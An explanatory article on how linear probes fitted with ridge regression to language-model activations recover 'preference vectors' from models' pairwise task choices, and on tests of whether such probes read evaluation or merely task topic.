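# Linear probes as a source of behavioural directions in language models, and how the training set shapes them

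## What is a linear probe, and why would its weights point to a behaviour?

A linear probe is a small statistical model that researchers fit to the internal activity of a neural network. It takes a list of numbers recorded inside the network while the network processes some text, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers choose the weights so that the sum predicts something they have measured separately, such as whether a sentence is true or how often a language model picks one task over others. They first used probes to find out what information a network holds at a given depth. In language models, they now also use probes to look for directions that govern behaviour. The weights of a fitted probe form a vector, and researchers often treat that vector as a candidate for such a direction, meaning that adding it to the model's activity should produce more of the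 behaviour and removing it should produce less.

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, did this for preference. They studied two open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They gave each model two tasks at a time and recorded which one it chose to complete. They used these choices to compute a score for each task, called its utility, and then fitted a probe to predict utilities from the model's internal numbers. They call the probe's weights the preference vector. "Preference" here means only that the models reliably pick some tasks over others.

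### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, the token's embedding. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which transforms each token's vector separately. Neither block replaces the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, and Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for studying and editing models from the inside, write the update as follows, leaving out the normalisation steps:

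x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

The running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes it as a communication channel between layers that does no processing of its own. Each layer takes its input from the stream through a linear map and adds its output back through another. That output stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. After the last layer, a linear map called the unembedding turns the vector into a score for every possible next token.

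An activation is the value of the residual stream at one token after one layer. It has hundreds of coordinates in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. There is no general reason for a single coordinate to mean anything. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space and adjusting the model's matrices to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are combinations of many coordinates, rather than expecting a single coordinate to represent a concept.

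### From a score to a direction

A probe computes the score w·x + b, where x is the activation, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The model stays frozen, so fitting changes only w and b. Researchers also choose where to take x from. Gilg and colleagues take it at the end-of-turn token, the special token that closes the user's message, where the activation can carry information from the whole task.

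An example with two coordinates shows why w is also a direction. Let w = (3, 4), b = 0 and x = (2, 1). The score is 3×2 + 4×1 = 10. The length of w is 5, so the unit vector in the same direction is (0.6, 0.8), and x extends 10/5 = 2 units along it. This number is the projection of x onto w. The rest of x, (2, 1) − 2×(0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), is perpendicular to w and adds nothing to the score. The activation (−2, 4) also scores 10, because it differs from (2, 1) only in a direction perpendicular to w. The score therefore depends only on how far an activation extends in the direction of w.

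Researchers compare two directions by their cosine similarity, which is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones; for x and w above it is about 0.89. Unlike in two dimensions, two random directions in 5,000 dimensions nearly always have a cosine between −0.05 and 0.05. A cosine of 0.3 is therefore far more than chance would give, but even directions with a cosine of 0.7 are about 45 degrees apart.

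The cosine similarity between two probes also depends partly on the coordinates in which the model happens to store its activations. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) explains why for the final layer. Multiplying the activations by any invertible matrix, and making the compensating change to the unembedding, leaves the next-token probabilities the same. Unlike a rotation, a general invertible matrix can change the angles between vectors, so training does not single out one correct way to measure cosine similarity.

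Two other measures describe how well a probe predicts. Pearson r is used for quantities and measures how closely two lists of numbers follow a straight line. It ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is used for labels with two values. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) rebuilt a published truth probe on the model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, and it separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

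Both measures leave the model alone. Three other techniques change activations while the model runs:

- Steering adds a multiple of a direction. Adding three unit lengths of w to the activation (2, 1) gives (3.8, 3.4), and the probe's score rises from 10 to 25.
- Ablation removes the component that lies along a direction. In the example it leaves (0.8, −0.6), with a score of 0.
- Activation patching copies activations from one run of the model into another. Zhang and colleagues illustrate it with a prompt about the Space Needle: experimenters corrupt the name so that the model no longer answers "Seattle", then restore activations from an intact run, one location at a time, and see which ones bring the answer back.

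### Why directions are plausible candidates

A language model's architecture gives one reason to expect that a weighted sum of its activations can recover a concept, although a deep nonlinear network could in principle store the concept in a form that no weighted sum would recover. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue that any feature the model passes on through a linear map has to occupy the same linear subspace in every context that expresses it. To test this, they trained a two-layer transformer on modular division and replaced the usual linear output map with a nonlinear one. The model reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. In some training runs the model arranged the numbers in an orderly circle, and in those runs the probe succeeded as well.

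The experiment supports the idea that linear outputs make linear storage more likely. The "Invariant Subspace Necessity" theorem is weaker than its name suggests, because it assumes that a linear map can recover the feature. It remains an open question whether a given behaviour depends on such a feature. A subspace can also have several dimensions, and a single direction is the simplest case.

Researchers were looking for concepts as directions before transformers existed. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues noticed that word vectors obey a rough arithmetic, in which "king" minus "queen" comes close to "man" minus "woman". The pattern was inconsistent. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) report in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that one well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in an early test but fewer than 30% in a larger one. In 2016 Guillaume Alain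 and Yoshua Bengio fitted linear probes to the intermediate layers of neural networks. Researchers soon questioned what such probes show. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 as a check on probe accuracy. In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues removed the information that a probe had found, measured how the model then performed, and found that a probe's success doesn't necessarily reflect how important the information is to the model. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues probed a small model trained on records of Othello games. Probes that distinguished white stones from black were 62–75% accurate, while probes that distinguished "my stone" from "your stone" were 99% accurate.

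The Othello result matters for behavioural probes because the activations were the same in both cases and only the label had changed. A probe may therefore fail because the researchers trained it to predict the wrong quantity. Even a probe that succeeds may have a label that is similar to, but not the same as, the quantity that the model computes.

Researchers have since found many other linearly readable concepts. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists the sentiment of film reviews, truthfulness, the latitude and longitude of places, political leaning, refusal and sycophancy. It also lists exceptions. Some models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a spiral. GPT-J and OLMo 7B have a linear representation of relations whose terms often occur together in text, such as country and capital, but researchers found none for rarer pairings such as company and chief executive.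 The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, that every feature is a direction, therefore looks wrong, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls it almost certainly false for transformer language models. The weak form, that some features are directions, is well supported but does not guarantee that any particular feature is one. Lee and colleagues add that a substantial fraction of the literature assumes the hypothesis to justify probes and steering vectors. Such papers do not add to the evidence for it.

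Some directions also change behaviour when researchers add them to a model's activations. In a well-known example, strengthening a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet made the model bring up the bridge. Gilg and colleagues cite refusal and persona traits as features that others have both decoded and manipulated in this way, and they set out to do the same for choice.

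### Four separate claims

Calling a probe's weights the direction that governs a behaviour involves four claims, each of which needs different evidence. The first is that the direction predicts the behaviour on new inputs. The second is that it tracks the quantity the researchers had in mind, not just something correlated with it. The third is that pushing activations along it changes the behaviour. The fourth is that the model relies on it when nobody intervenes.

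Prediction is the easiest to check. Researchers apply the probe to examples left out of the fitting and compute Pearson r or AUROC. On unseen tasks, Gilg and colleagues report r ≈ 0.87 for Gemma and r ≈ 0.94 for Qwen.

A high score doesn't show what the probe has picked up. Park and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which the French texts are disproportionately about men. A probe trained on it to detect French can also pick up maleness, which improves its score. With preferences, the obvious danger is that the probe picks up subject matter. If a model usually turns down harmful requests and usually accepts mathematics, a probe that detects only the topic will predict many of its choices. Gilg and colleagues distinguish between representing an ice cream as cold, which is a description, and representing it as good, which is an evaluation. They want the preference vector to be evaluative.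 Showing that it is requires cases in which the description stays the same and the evaluation changes.

A direction that predicts a behaviour may not influence it. Suppose a model's choice depends only on the first of two coordinates, but the second is an exact copy of the first on all the text anyone has collected. A probe with weights (0, 1) then predicts the choice as well as one with weights (1, 0), even though adding (1, 0) to the activations changes the choice and adding (0, 1) does nothing. Collecting more text on which the coordinates match would not show which direction affects the choice.

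Park and colleagues prove a related result. They show that the vector that measures a concept and the vector that changes it belong to different spaces, and that converting one into the other requires a specially constructed way of measuring angles. In the raw coordinates, nothing guarantees that the two vectors point in the same direction. In the two models that Gilg and colleagues studied, better prediction did not bring better control. Steering with the preference vector changed Gemma's choices, but with the methods they tried it had no comparable effect on Qwen, even though the probe predicts better on Qwen.

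Even successful steering does not show whether the model uses the direction without intervention. In a modified version of the invented model, a later layer responds to the second coordinate, but only above a value of 10, and ordinary text keeps that coordinate between −3 and 3. Adding 15 units now changes the choice, but setting the coordinate to zero on ordinary text has no effect because it was already well below the threshold. Steering therefore changes the behaviour through a mechanism that ordinary text does not activate.

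A real network can also hold information that it no longer uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes a transformer that counts objects in images. In its final layers, probes recover the count accurately from the tokens that cover the objects, but those tokens have no causal influence on the answer. In the middle layers, the object tokens do influence the answer, although probes recover the count from them only weakly. These results come from one image model on one narrow task, so they don't establish how common the mismatch is in language models.

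Ablation and patching test whether a model ordinarily relies on a direction. Removing the truth probe's whole direction from Gemma-2-9B-Instruct changed about 18% of the model's true-or-false answers, so the model partly relied on it. A null result would be harder to interpret, because if the invented model used both copies of its coordinate, removing one might still leave every choice unchanged.

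Zhang and colleagues describe the usual role of probing as shortlisting layers and components for causal tests. A probe direction is likewise a candidate for testing. It is one direction among many in a space with thousands of dimensions, and there is good reason to test it because positions along it correlate with the behaviour. It remains a candidate until someone shows that the model's ordinary behaviour depends on it, because a direction can predict the behaviour, and even steer it successfully, when the model normally produces that behaviour through a different mechanism.

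## How is a ridge probe fitted to a model's choices?

The model chooses between two tasks at a time, but a linear probe predicts one number for each task, so Gilg and colleagues first had to convert the choices into utilities. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had worked out how to do this in *Utility Engineering*, while studying whether language models have consistent values.

### Recording the choices

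Mazeika and colleagues used 500 short descriptions of events, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They measured stated preferences by giving 23 models two events at a time, asking which the model would prefer, and allowing only the answers "A" and "B". Gilg and colleagues replaced the events with tasks and told the model to choose one of two, begin its reply with "Task A:" or "Task B:", and then complete the task it named. Their prompt appears in *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier write-up of the same project.

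The task pool contains 6,000 prompts from five public sources. Gilg and colleagues used 4,000 of them to fit the probe, 1,000 to choose the penalty strength and 1,000 to test the result. The 4,000 training tasks break down roughly as follows:

| Source | Kind of prompt | Training tasks |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Messages from real ChatGPT users | about 1,000 |
| Alpaca | Short instructions and requests for information | about 1,000 |
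| MATH | Competition mathematics | about 1,000 |
| STRESS-TEST | Requests that set two values against each other | about 600 |
| BailBench | Prompts likely to make a model refuse, many of them harmful | about 400 |

They also had a language model assign each task to one of 14 topics. Two language models agreed on the topic for 88% of the 2,822 tasks used to check the labels.

The order of two options can affect which one a model chooses. When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o a choice between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it took the money in both orders, and at $1,000 it took the car in both orders. They concluded that GPT-4o answers "A" when it is indifferent. To cancel the effect, they showed every pair in both orders, usually ten times each, and pooled the answers. Utilities fitted to pooled answers predicted held-out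 choices markedly better than utilities fitted without pooling. This is a good reason to pool, but it doesn't establish that the model is indifferent, because pooling would also help if a position bias were overriding weak preferences.

When measuring utilities, Gilg and colleagues saved compute by showing each pair in a single random order, so a bias towards one position adds noise to the picks without favouring any particular task. They used both orders in their steering experiments.

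The other practical problem is the number of pairs, which is almost 18 million for a pool of 6,000 tasks. Researchers can cover every pair only when the set is small. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) applied the same utility model to just 144 scenarios, and asking about all 10,296 pairs ten times each still took 102,960 queries.

For larger sets, Mazeika and colleagues choose the pairs as they go. They begin with a random selection in which every option appears equally often, and fit provisional utilities to the answers. They then choose new pairs of options that have similar provisional utilities and have each been compared only a few times, query the model on those pairs, and fit again. Pairs with similar utilities are the most informative, because another query usually adds very little when the provisional utilities already imply that the model will pick one task 99% of the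 time. The earlier write-up used this procedure on 10,000 tasks, with about 15 comparisons per task.

### From picks to utilities

The utility model goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who proposed it in 1927. It assumes that the appeal of a task varies from one occasion to the next, following a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that the model picks whichever task has the greater appeal at that moment. If the two tasks vary independently, the probability of picking A over B is

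P(A over B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The mean μ is the task's utility. If the square root has the same value for every pair, it can serve as the unit of measurement, and the formula becomes

P(A over B) = Φ(μA − μB)

In the model given in the earlier write-up, two tasks with equal utilities are each chosen half the time. If the utilities differ by 0.5, the task with the higher utility has a 69% chance of being chosen. The chance rises to 84% for a difference of 1 and 98% for a difference of 2.

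Researchers find the utilities by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the recorded picks as probable as possible. Suppose a model picks A over B in 84 of 100 trials and B over C in 84 of 100. The best-fitting utilities put A one unit above B and B one unit above C. They also imply that the model would pick A over C about 98% of the time, even though that pair was never tested. If the pair were tested and the model picked A only 80 times in 100, no three utilities could match all three results, and the best-fitting values would be a compromise. In a pool of thousands of tasks, every utility is a compromise between the results of comparisons with many other tasks.

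The picks determine only the differences between utilities, so adding 5 to every utility leaves every probability the same. In the version with a separate σ for each task, doubling all the means and standard deviations also leaves the probabilities the same. A utility of 2 therefore has no meaning outside the fit that produced it. This is one reason to evaluate the probe with Pearson r, which doesn't change when the utilities or the probe's predictions are shifted by a constant or multiplied by a positive one.

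Position bias pulls utilities closer together even when it favours no task. Suppose task A's true utility is 1 higher than task B's, and being listed first adds 1 to a task's appeal. The model then picks A 98% of the time when A comes first and 50% of the time when it comes second. The average is 74%, which still puts A ahead of B but corresponds to a gap of only 0.64.

A single number per task can describe a model's choices only if those choices are reasonably consistent. Mazeika and colleagues looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, and found them in fewer than 1% of sampled triples in the largest models. They studied stated preferences between events, so the figure may not carry over exactly to tasks. For tasks, the earlier write-up reports a stability test on Gemma, in which three repeat runs with different random seeds gave utilities that correlated at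 0.94 with the original ones.

### One activation per task

The activations come from separate runs, in which Gilg and colleagues gave the model each task alone, as a user would, without mentioning a choice. They recorded the residual stream near the end of the user's message. The probe's score for a task therefore cannot depend on what else was on offer. To predict a choice between two tasks, they scored each one separately and predicted that the model would choose the one with the higher score.

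They had to decide which token and which layer to record, and they did so by comparing accuracy on held-out tasks. They considered four positions:

- the end-of-turn token;
- the token after it, which names the assistant as the next speaker;
- the last token before the model's reply begins;
- the average over all the tokens of the task itself.

On Gemma, the first three had Pearson r values within 0.01 of one another, and the average over the task was visibly worse, probably because most tokens in a task come before some of the instructions and their activations cannot reflect what follows. The researchers chose the end-of-turn token for Gemma and the last token before the reply for Qwen, where it did slightly better.

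The choice of layer matters more, but only in the first half of the network. Gemma has 62 layers, and a probe on layer 2 already reached r ≈ 0.6. Accuracy then rose smoothly to a plateau between layers 26 and 35 and declined slowly after it. It peaked at 0.825 for the end-of-turn token, at layer 32, and at 0.835 for the token that names the assistant, at layer 29. Layer 32 became the standard layer for Gemma's preference vector, though the differences within the plateau are small enough to give little reason to prefer one layer to another. The values in this layer sweep are lower than the 0.867 that Gilg and colleagues report as their main result for Gemma, so they are useful mainly for comparing layers. On Qwen, accuracy peaked at layer 38.

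### The ridge fit

The 4,000 training activations form a table X with one row per task and one column per coordinate, and the utilities form a list y. Subtracting the mean from each column of X and from y removes the constant b, so only the weights w remain to be fitted. Ordinary least squares would choose the w that minimizes the sum of squared prediction errors, ‖y − Xw‖².

On Gemma this has no unique answer. The residual stream has 5,376 coordinates, so there are more weights than tasks. Infinitely many weight vectors reproduce the training utilities perfectly, including all the noise in them, and most would predict new tasks badly. Ridge regression adds a penalty on the squared length of the weight vector and minimises

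‖y − Xw‖² + α‖w‖²

The penalty strength α sets how much accuracy on the training tasks the fit gives up to keep the weights small. Setting the derivative to zero gives (XᵀX + αI)w = Xᵀy, where I is the identity matrix, and therefore

w = (XᵀX + αI)⁻¹Xᵀy

For any α above zero, the matrix in brackets has an inverse, so there is exactly one solution.

The penalty does not shrink all parts of w equally. The singular value decomposition of X describes the activations by a set of perpendicular directions, each with a singular value s. The square s² is the sum of the squared positions of all the tasks along that direction, so dividing it by the number of tasks gives the variance of the activations there. Along each direction, ridge regression keeps a fraction

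s² / (s² + α)

of the weight that least squares would assign. At α = 1,000, a direction with s² = 10,000 keeps 91% of its weight, while one with s² = 100 keeps 9%. Where the activations do not vary at all, the weight is zero.

This uneven shrinkage changes the vector's direction. If least squares gives equal weight to the two directions in the example, ridge regression weights them ten to one, and the new vector lies about 39 degrees from the old one. Shrinking low-variance directions more is statistically sound, because the data contain little information about their proper weights and noise in the utilities can easily make those weights large. But a direction's variance across a task pool does not measure how much the model relies on it when choosing. A model could base its choices on a feature that varies little, and ridge regression would then give more weight to features that vary a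 lot and happen to correlate with it.

Gilg and colleagues chose α by fitting the probe at several values and comparing Pearson r on the 1,000 validation tasks. At layer 32 of Gemma, r was 0.865 at α = 1,000, 0.870 at 4,642 and 0.862 at 21,544. The correlation hardly changes over this range, but the probe's direction could still change because increasing α shrinks weaker components proportionally more. A component with s² = 10,000 keeps 91% of its least-squares weight at the lowest of these three values and 32% at the highest.

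Mazeika and colleagues trained their probe directly on the choices, without fitting utilities first. The probe predicted the mean and variance of each event's utility from the activations. In larger models, it was nearly as accurate as utilities fitted without activations. If utilities are fitted first, the ridge formula gives the weights directly, but it treats all utilities as equally well measured, even though some rest on noisier comparisons than others.

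### Standardising the coordinates

The penalty also depends on the units of each coordinate. A coordinate that ranges over hundreds needs only a tiny weight to affect the score, so the penalty hardly touches it. One that ranges over hundredths needs a large weight, which the penalty makes expensive. To put coordinates on an equal footing, the earlier write-up standardised them before fitting. For each coordinate, this means subtracting its mean m and dividing by its standard deviation d:

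z = (x − m) / d

Both numbers should come from the training tasks alone, so that the test tasks don't affect the fit. *Probes*, the documentation for a toolkit for training probes on personas, describes this practice. The toolkit uses ridge regression for numerical targets and classifiers for labels.

A probe fitted to standardised coordinates z has weights v for those coordinates. To use the probe on the model's own activations, researchers divide each weight by the standard deviation of its coordinate, w = v/d, and adjust the constant to match. This changes the weight vector but not the scores. For example, if two coordinates have standard deviations of 10 and 0.5 and standardised weights of (1, 1), the converted weights are (0.1, 2). The two weight vectors differ in direction by about 42 degrees, even though they belong to the same probe. Anyone who compares two probes by cosine similarity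 therefore has to express both in the same coordinates.

The conversion matters more for steering, because converting to raw units divides weights by each coordinate's standard deviation but multiplies movements by it. Moving one standard deviation along both coordinates adds (10, 0.5) to the raw activation, whereas adding a multiple of the weights moves it along (0.1, 2). Both raise the score, but the two directions are about 84 degrees apart and could affect the model quite differently.

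### How well the probe predicts

Gilg and colleagues took the training utilities from one round of choices and the test utilities from an independent round with different tasks, so no comparison could influence both. The probes' predictions correlated with the test utilities at 0.867 on Gemma and 0.943 on Qwen. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variance in utilities that the probes account for, about 75% and 89%. The paper's main text describes a test pool of 1,000 tasks, while an appendix refers to 4,000 held-out tasks. The difference matters little, because even with 1,000 tasks the 95% interval around 0.867 would be about 0.85 to 0.88.

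Some of the remaining error comes from noise in the measured utilities. If repeated measurements correlate at 0.94 and their errors are independent, even a perfect predictor of the underlying utilities would correlate with a single measurement at only √0.94, or about 0.97. Gemma's probe is clearly below that limit, so this noise does not explain most of its error.

Accuracy on pairs is easier to interpret than r. In the earlier write-up, a probe trained on 10,000 tasks reached r = 0.86 on Gemma and correctly predicted the model's choice in 77% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The ceiling was about 87%, the share of pairs in which the fitted utilities themselves matched the model's choice.

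The earlier write-up also reports results from the same procedure on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The best probe reached r = 0.915, at layer 18. Probes have therefore reached high correlations on three models from different developers. All of these tests used new tasks from the same sources as the training tasks. Gilg and colleagues separately tested probes on topics left out of training.

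### The same method with a different label

The ridge calculation also works for labels other than preferences. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear representations of political perspective emerge in large language models*, used it to predict the political positions of 552 US politicians. Their label was the DW-NOMINATE score, which political scientists compute from votes in Congress and which runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right). They asked three chat models, each with about 7 billion parameters, to generate a statement by each politician. They recorded the activations of individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block, rather than the residual stream, and fitted one ridge probe per head.

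They fitted the probes on half of the politicians, tested them on the other half, and then swapped the halves. When they averaged the predictions of the 32 most accurate heads, the rank correlation with the real scores was 0.870 for Llama-2-7b-chat, 0.864 for Mistral-7b-instruct and 0.885 for Vicuna-7b. (Rank correlation compares order rather than exact values.) The same probes' predictions for 400 news outlets correlated with published ratings of political slant at between 0.72 and 0.80.

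Two further checks test whether a linear probe is suitable. Replacing the ridge probe with a small neural network changed the accuracy of the best head by only about 0.01 in each model. When Kim and colleagues distorted the political scale with nonlinear transformations, the linear probe explained 61% of the variance or less, down from 82%. A linear probe that could fit any label would have done equally well on every version of the scale, so the activations follow the original scale more closely than arbitrary versions of it.

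The calculation is the same in both applications, but the labels differ. A DW-NOMINATE score is based on how a person voted, so the probe finds information that the model has learned about someone else. A utility is based on the model's own choices, which is the only reason to connect the direction with the model's behaviour.

### What utilities leave out

A model can decline both tasks, but the utility model cannot represent that answer. GPT-OSS-120B refused about 35% of the time on harmful requests, 34% on security and legal topics and 26% on attempts to manipulate the model. Probes were less accurate on these topics, and the earlier write-up suggests this is because refusals distorted the utilities the probes were fitted to. This explanation is plausible but untested. Safety researchers would most want accurate utilities on these tasks.

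Reducing a task's many comparisons to one utility score also discards any preference that depends on the particular pair. For example, a model might prefer a poem to a proof, the proof to a translation, and the translation to the poem. The utility model would treat this cycle as random variation in the replies, and the two are hard to distinguish with a limited number of comparisons per task.

The utilities also depend on how researchers put the question, though small changes in wording seem to have little effect. Mazeika and colleagues varied the language, punctuation, phrasing and option labels, and the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini correlated strongly across versions. When Gilg and colleagues added the instruction "You are a helpful assistant." for Gemma, the new utilities correlated at 0.975 with the originals on a sample of 200 tasks. These tests do not cover larger changes of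 format, such as asking for a rating instead of a choice. Gilg and colleagues cite a warning by Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell that the format of the questions substantially shapes what researchers measure.

Utilities that predict a model's choices well may still predict little about its other behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested whether models produce better work when a preferred outcome depends on it. The researchers fitted 28 sets of utilities, each of which predicted more than 85% of held-out choices. They then gave models the same assignment twice, framed as a competition entry, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version and the bottom third in the other. Judges compared the work across 8,400 pairs of prompts. The paper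 describes the result as a gap between utility and behaviour, in which preferences fail to act as incentives. A probe trained on such utilities learns to predict which option a model picks, so its accuracy is not evidence of how much effort the model will put into getting that option.

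## Does the probe read what the model prefers, or what the task is about?

A probe that detects only the topic of a task can look very accurate. Suppose half the tasks are mathematics problems with an average utility of 1, the other half are harmful requests with an average utility of −1, and utilities within each half have a standard deviation of 0.5. A detector that outputs 1 for mathematics and −1 for harmful requests correlates with the utilities at 0.89, higher than the 0.867 that Gilg and colleagues report for Gemma. Yet it cannot tell which mathematics problem the model would rather solve.

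*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* sets two conditions for calling a representation evaluative. It must encode how much value something has for the system, and it must play a causal role in what the system chooses. Tests that only read the probe's score give evidence about the first condition.

### Topics the probe has never seen

In the leave-one-topic-out test, Gilg and colleagues trained the probe on 13 of their 14 topics, scored the tasks in the remaining one, repeated this for every topic and pooled the predictions. A probe that had learned only the average utility of each topic would have no basis for predicting utilities in a new one. The correlation fell from 0.867 to about 0.834 on Gemma and from 0.943 to about 0.872 on Qwen. The share of variance explained dropped by about 6 percentage points on Gemma but 13 on Qwen, which suggests that the Qwen probe benefited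 more from training on the topic it was tested on.

The test rules out a simple lookup table of topics, but the probe could still rely on descriptive features that several topics share. Harmful requests, security and legal questions, and attempts to manipulate the model count as separate topics, but a probe trained on two of them can learn that dangerous-sounding prompts have low utility and apply this to the third. Pooling the predictions also raises the probe's score if it places a whole unfamiliar topic at roughly the right level, even if it orders the tasks within that topic badly.

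### How far a description of the text goes

Another approach is to measure how well a description of the task predicts utilities without the model's activations. Gilg and colleagues used Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a text encoder, or network that converts a passage into a single vector, usually for search. A text encoder doesn't choose between tasks, so they expected its vectors to be mainly descriptive. They fitted a linear probe on these vectors to predict the same utilities. The probe on the model's activations predicted them better for both Gemma and Qwen, and its lead grew when they left a topic out of training.

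The size of that lead depends heavily on the encoder. The earlier write-up used a much smaller one, with 22 million parameters, and reported a cross-topic correlation of 0.35, compared with 0.82 for Gemma's activations. A reader called this an unfair baseline and suggested the Qwen encoder. The author tried it, and it came close to the 0.63 cross-topic correlation of a third probe, fitted on the base version of Gemma. Much of the original gap therefore came from the weak encoder, and a still better one might close more of it.

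The base version of Gemma, which had learned only to continue text, had activations that predicted the instruction-trained model's utilities, but less well than the trained model's own activations did. The gap was largest on safety-related topics, mathematics and coding. Developers concentrate on these areas after the first stage of training, so one would expect this pattern if the probe on the trained model reads preferences that later training instilled. But the author also took the activations at different tokens, using the last token of the prompt for the base model and the token that opens the assistant's turn for the trained model. He pointed out in reply to a comment that later training might simply teach a model to gather information at the turn boundary.

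The commenter suggested a cleaner design using two models with different preferences. Researchers would fit probes on each model's activations to predict both that model's choices and the other's. If one model's activations simply represented the tasks better, they should predict both models' choices better. That explanation would be ruled out if each model's activations predicted its own choices best.

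Another puzzle is why a base model's activations predict preferences at all. The write-up offers two explanations. A base model may already represent what the character it is writing would value, or it may have descriptive features that correlate with value, which later training connects to choice.

*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) provides some evidence for such a connection. Models wrote passages about two zones with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7", and then chose between them. In the best-controlled experiment, the models wrote everything without steering. The researchers then ran the finished text through the model again, added a vector for pleasant or unpleasant states only while it processed the passages about one zone, and switched the steering off before the choice. The visible text was identical in every condition, so only the model's stored intermediate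 results could differ.

Positive steering moved the choice towards the steered zone, and negative steering moved it away. In the OLMo-2-32B family, the effect was nearly absent in the base model, small after fine-tuning on example replies, and emerged mainly during direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse replies. This fits the explanation that later training connects existing features to choice. However, Berg and Kaiser built their vector from passages about moods rather than from task choices, and the effect was not robust on Gemma-3-27B, the main model in the preference study.

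### The same task in a different context

A more direct test is to keep the task fixed and change what the model prefers. If the probe detects only the task's content, its score should stay the same.

The earlier write-up used eight subjects that the training topics did not single out, including cheese, cats, gardening and rainy weather. For each subject, the author wrote a prompt telling Gemma that it adored the subject, another telling it that it hated the subject, and six tasks about the subject. For each task, he compared the change in how often Gemma chose it with the change in its probe score. The correlation was 0.65 across all tasks and 0.95 on tasks about the subject named in the prompt. The second figure makes the probe look slightly better than it is, because half the prompts push preferences up and half push them down, so a probe that got only the sign right would already get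 a high correlation.

In the same experiment, the author also measured a full set of choices under each prompt and fitted new utilities, which correlated with the original ones at only 0.11. The old probe, applied to activations recorded with the prompt in place, predicted the new utilities at 0.63 and picked the right task in 66% of pairs. A score that depended only on the task could hardly have done this, because it would have stayed the same while the ranking changed almost completely.

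In those prompts, the stated preference didn't conflict with any other. The next design told Gemma that it hated cheese and then offered it a mathematics problem about cheese, so the stated preference conflicted with its usual liking for mathematics. Changes in the probe's score correlated with changes in Gemma's choices at 0.86. A further version used opposing prompts, such as "You love cheese; you find math tedious" and its reverse, across 48 conditions, and the correlation was 0.88. Both prompts in a pair name the same two things, so a probe that responded only to words shared between the prompt and the task would have given both the same score.

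The smallest change was to one sentence in a ten-sentence biography. One version ended with an interest, such as a fascination with TED talks on AI, and another ended by calling the same talks painfully dull. The probe scored 50 tasks under both versions. On Gemma, it ranked the task that matched the interest first in 36 of 40 comparisons and second, behind a similar task, in the other four. Gilg and colleagues repeated the test on Qwen, where the matching task ranked first in 26 of 28 comparisons, and both misses involved the same mathematics problem.

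Gilg and colleagues argue that a descriptive probe should not respond to this edit. That is true of a probe that reads only what the task is about, but the edited sentence changes the description of the character. A model could represent that the person in the biography finds these talks dull, as it would for a character in a novel. The authors concede that their tests do not hold every descriptive feature of the context fixed.

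### Harmful requests and an evil persona

Harmfulness is the descriptive feature most likely to be mistaken for preference, because the Assistant avoids harmful requests and the probe scores them low. To separate the two, Gilg and colleagues gave the model a persona called Damien Kross, who enjoys cruelty for its own sake. In earlier experiments with this persona, harmful requests became Gemma's favourite topic by a wide margin. A probe that reads the persona's preferences should therefore score harmful requests higher than harmless ones, while a probe that reads harmfulness should still score them lower.

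The researchers took about 500 harmful prompts and had a language model write a harmless version of each. They kept a pair when at least two of three judge models agreed on both labels, and in a small blind check their own labels matched the judges' on 29 of 30 prompts. On Gemma, the probe's average score for harmful prompts minus its average for harmless ones rose from −4.52 under the Assistant to +1.15 under the evil persona. The same difference stayed negative for the text encoder. A fixed measure of harmfulness can't produce this reversal, so it is the best single piece of evidence that the probe reads something about the character's preferences.

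The reversal also appeared only on Gemma, and only when the researchers placed the text in the model's own reply and read the probe at the end of it. At the end of the user's message, where they had trained the Gemma probe, the gap shrank towards zero but harmful prompts still scored lower. On Qwen, the gap shrank at both positions but didn't reverse at either.

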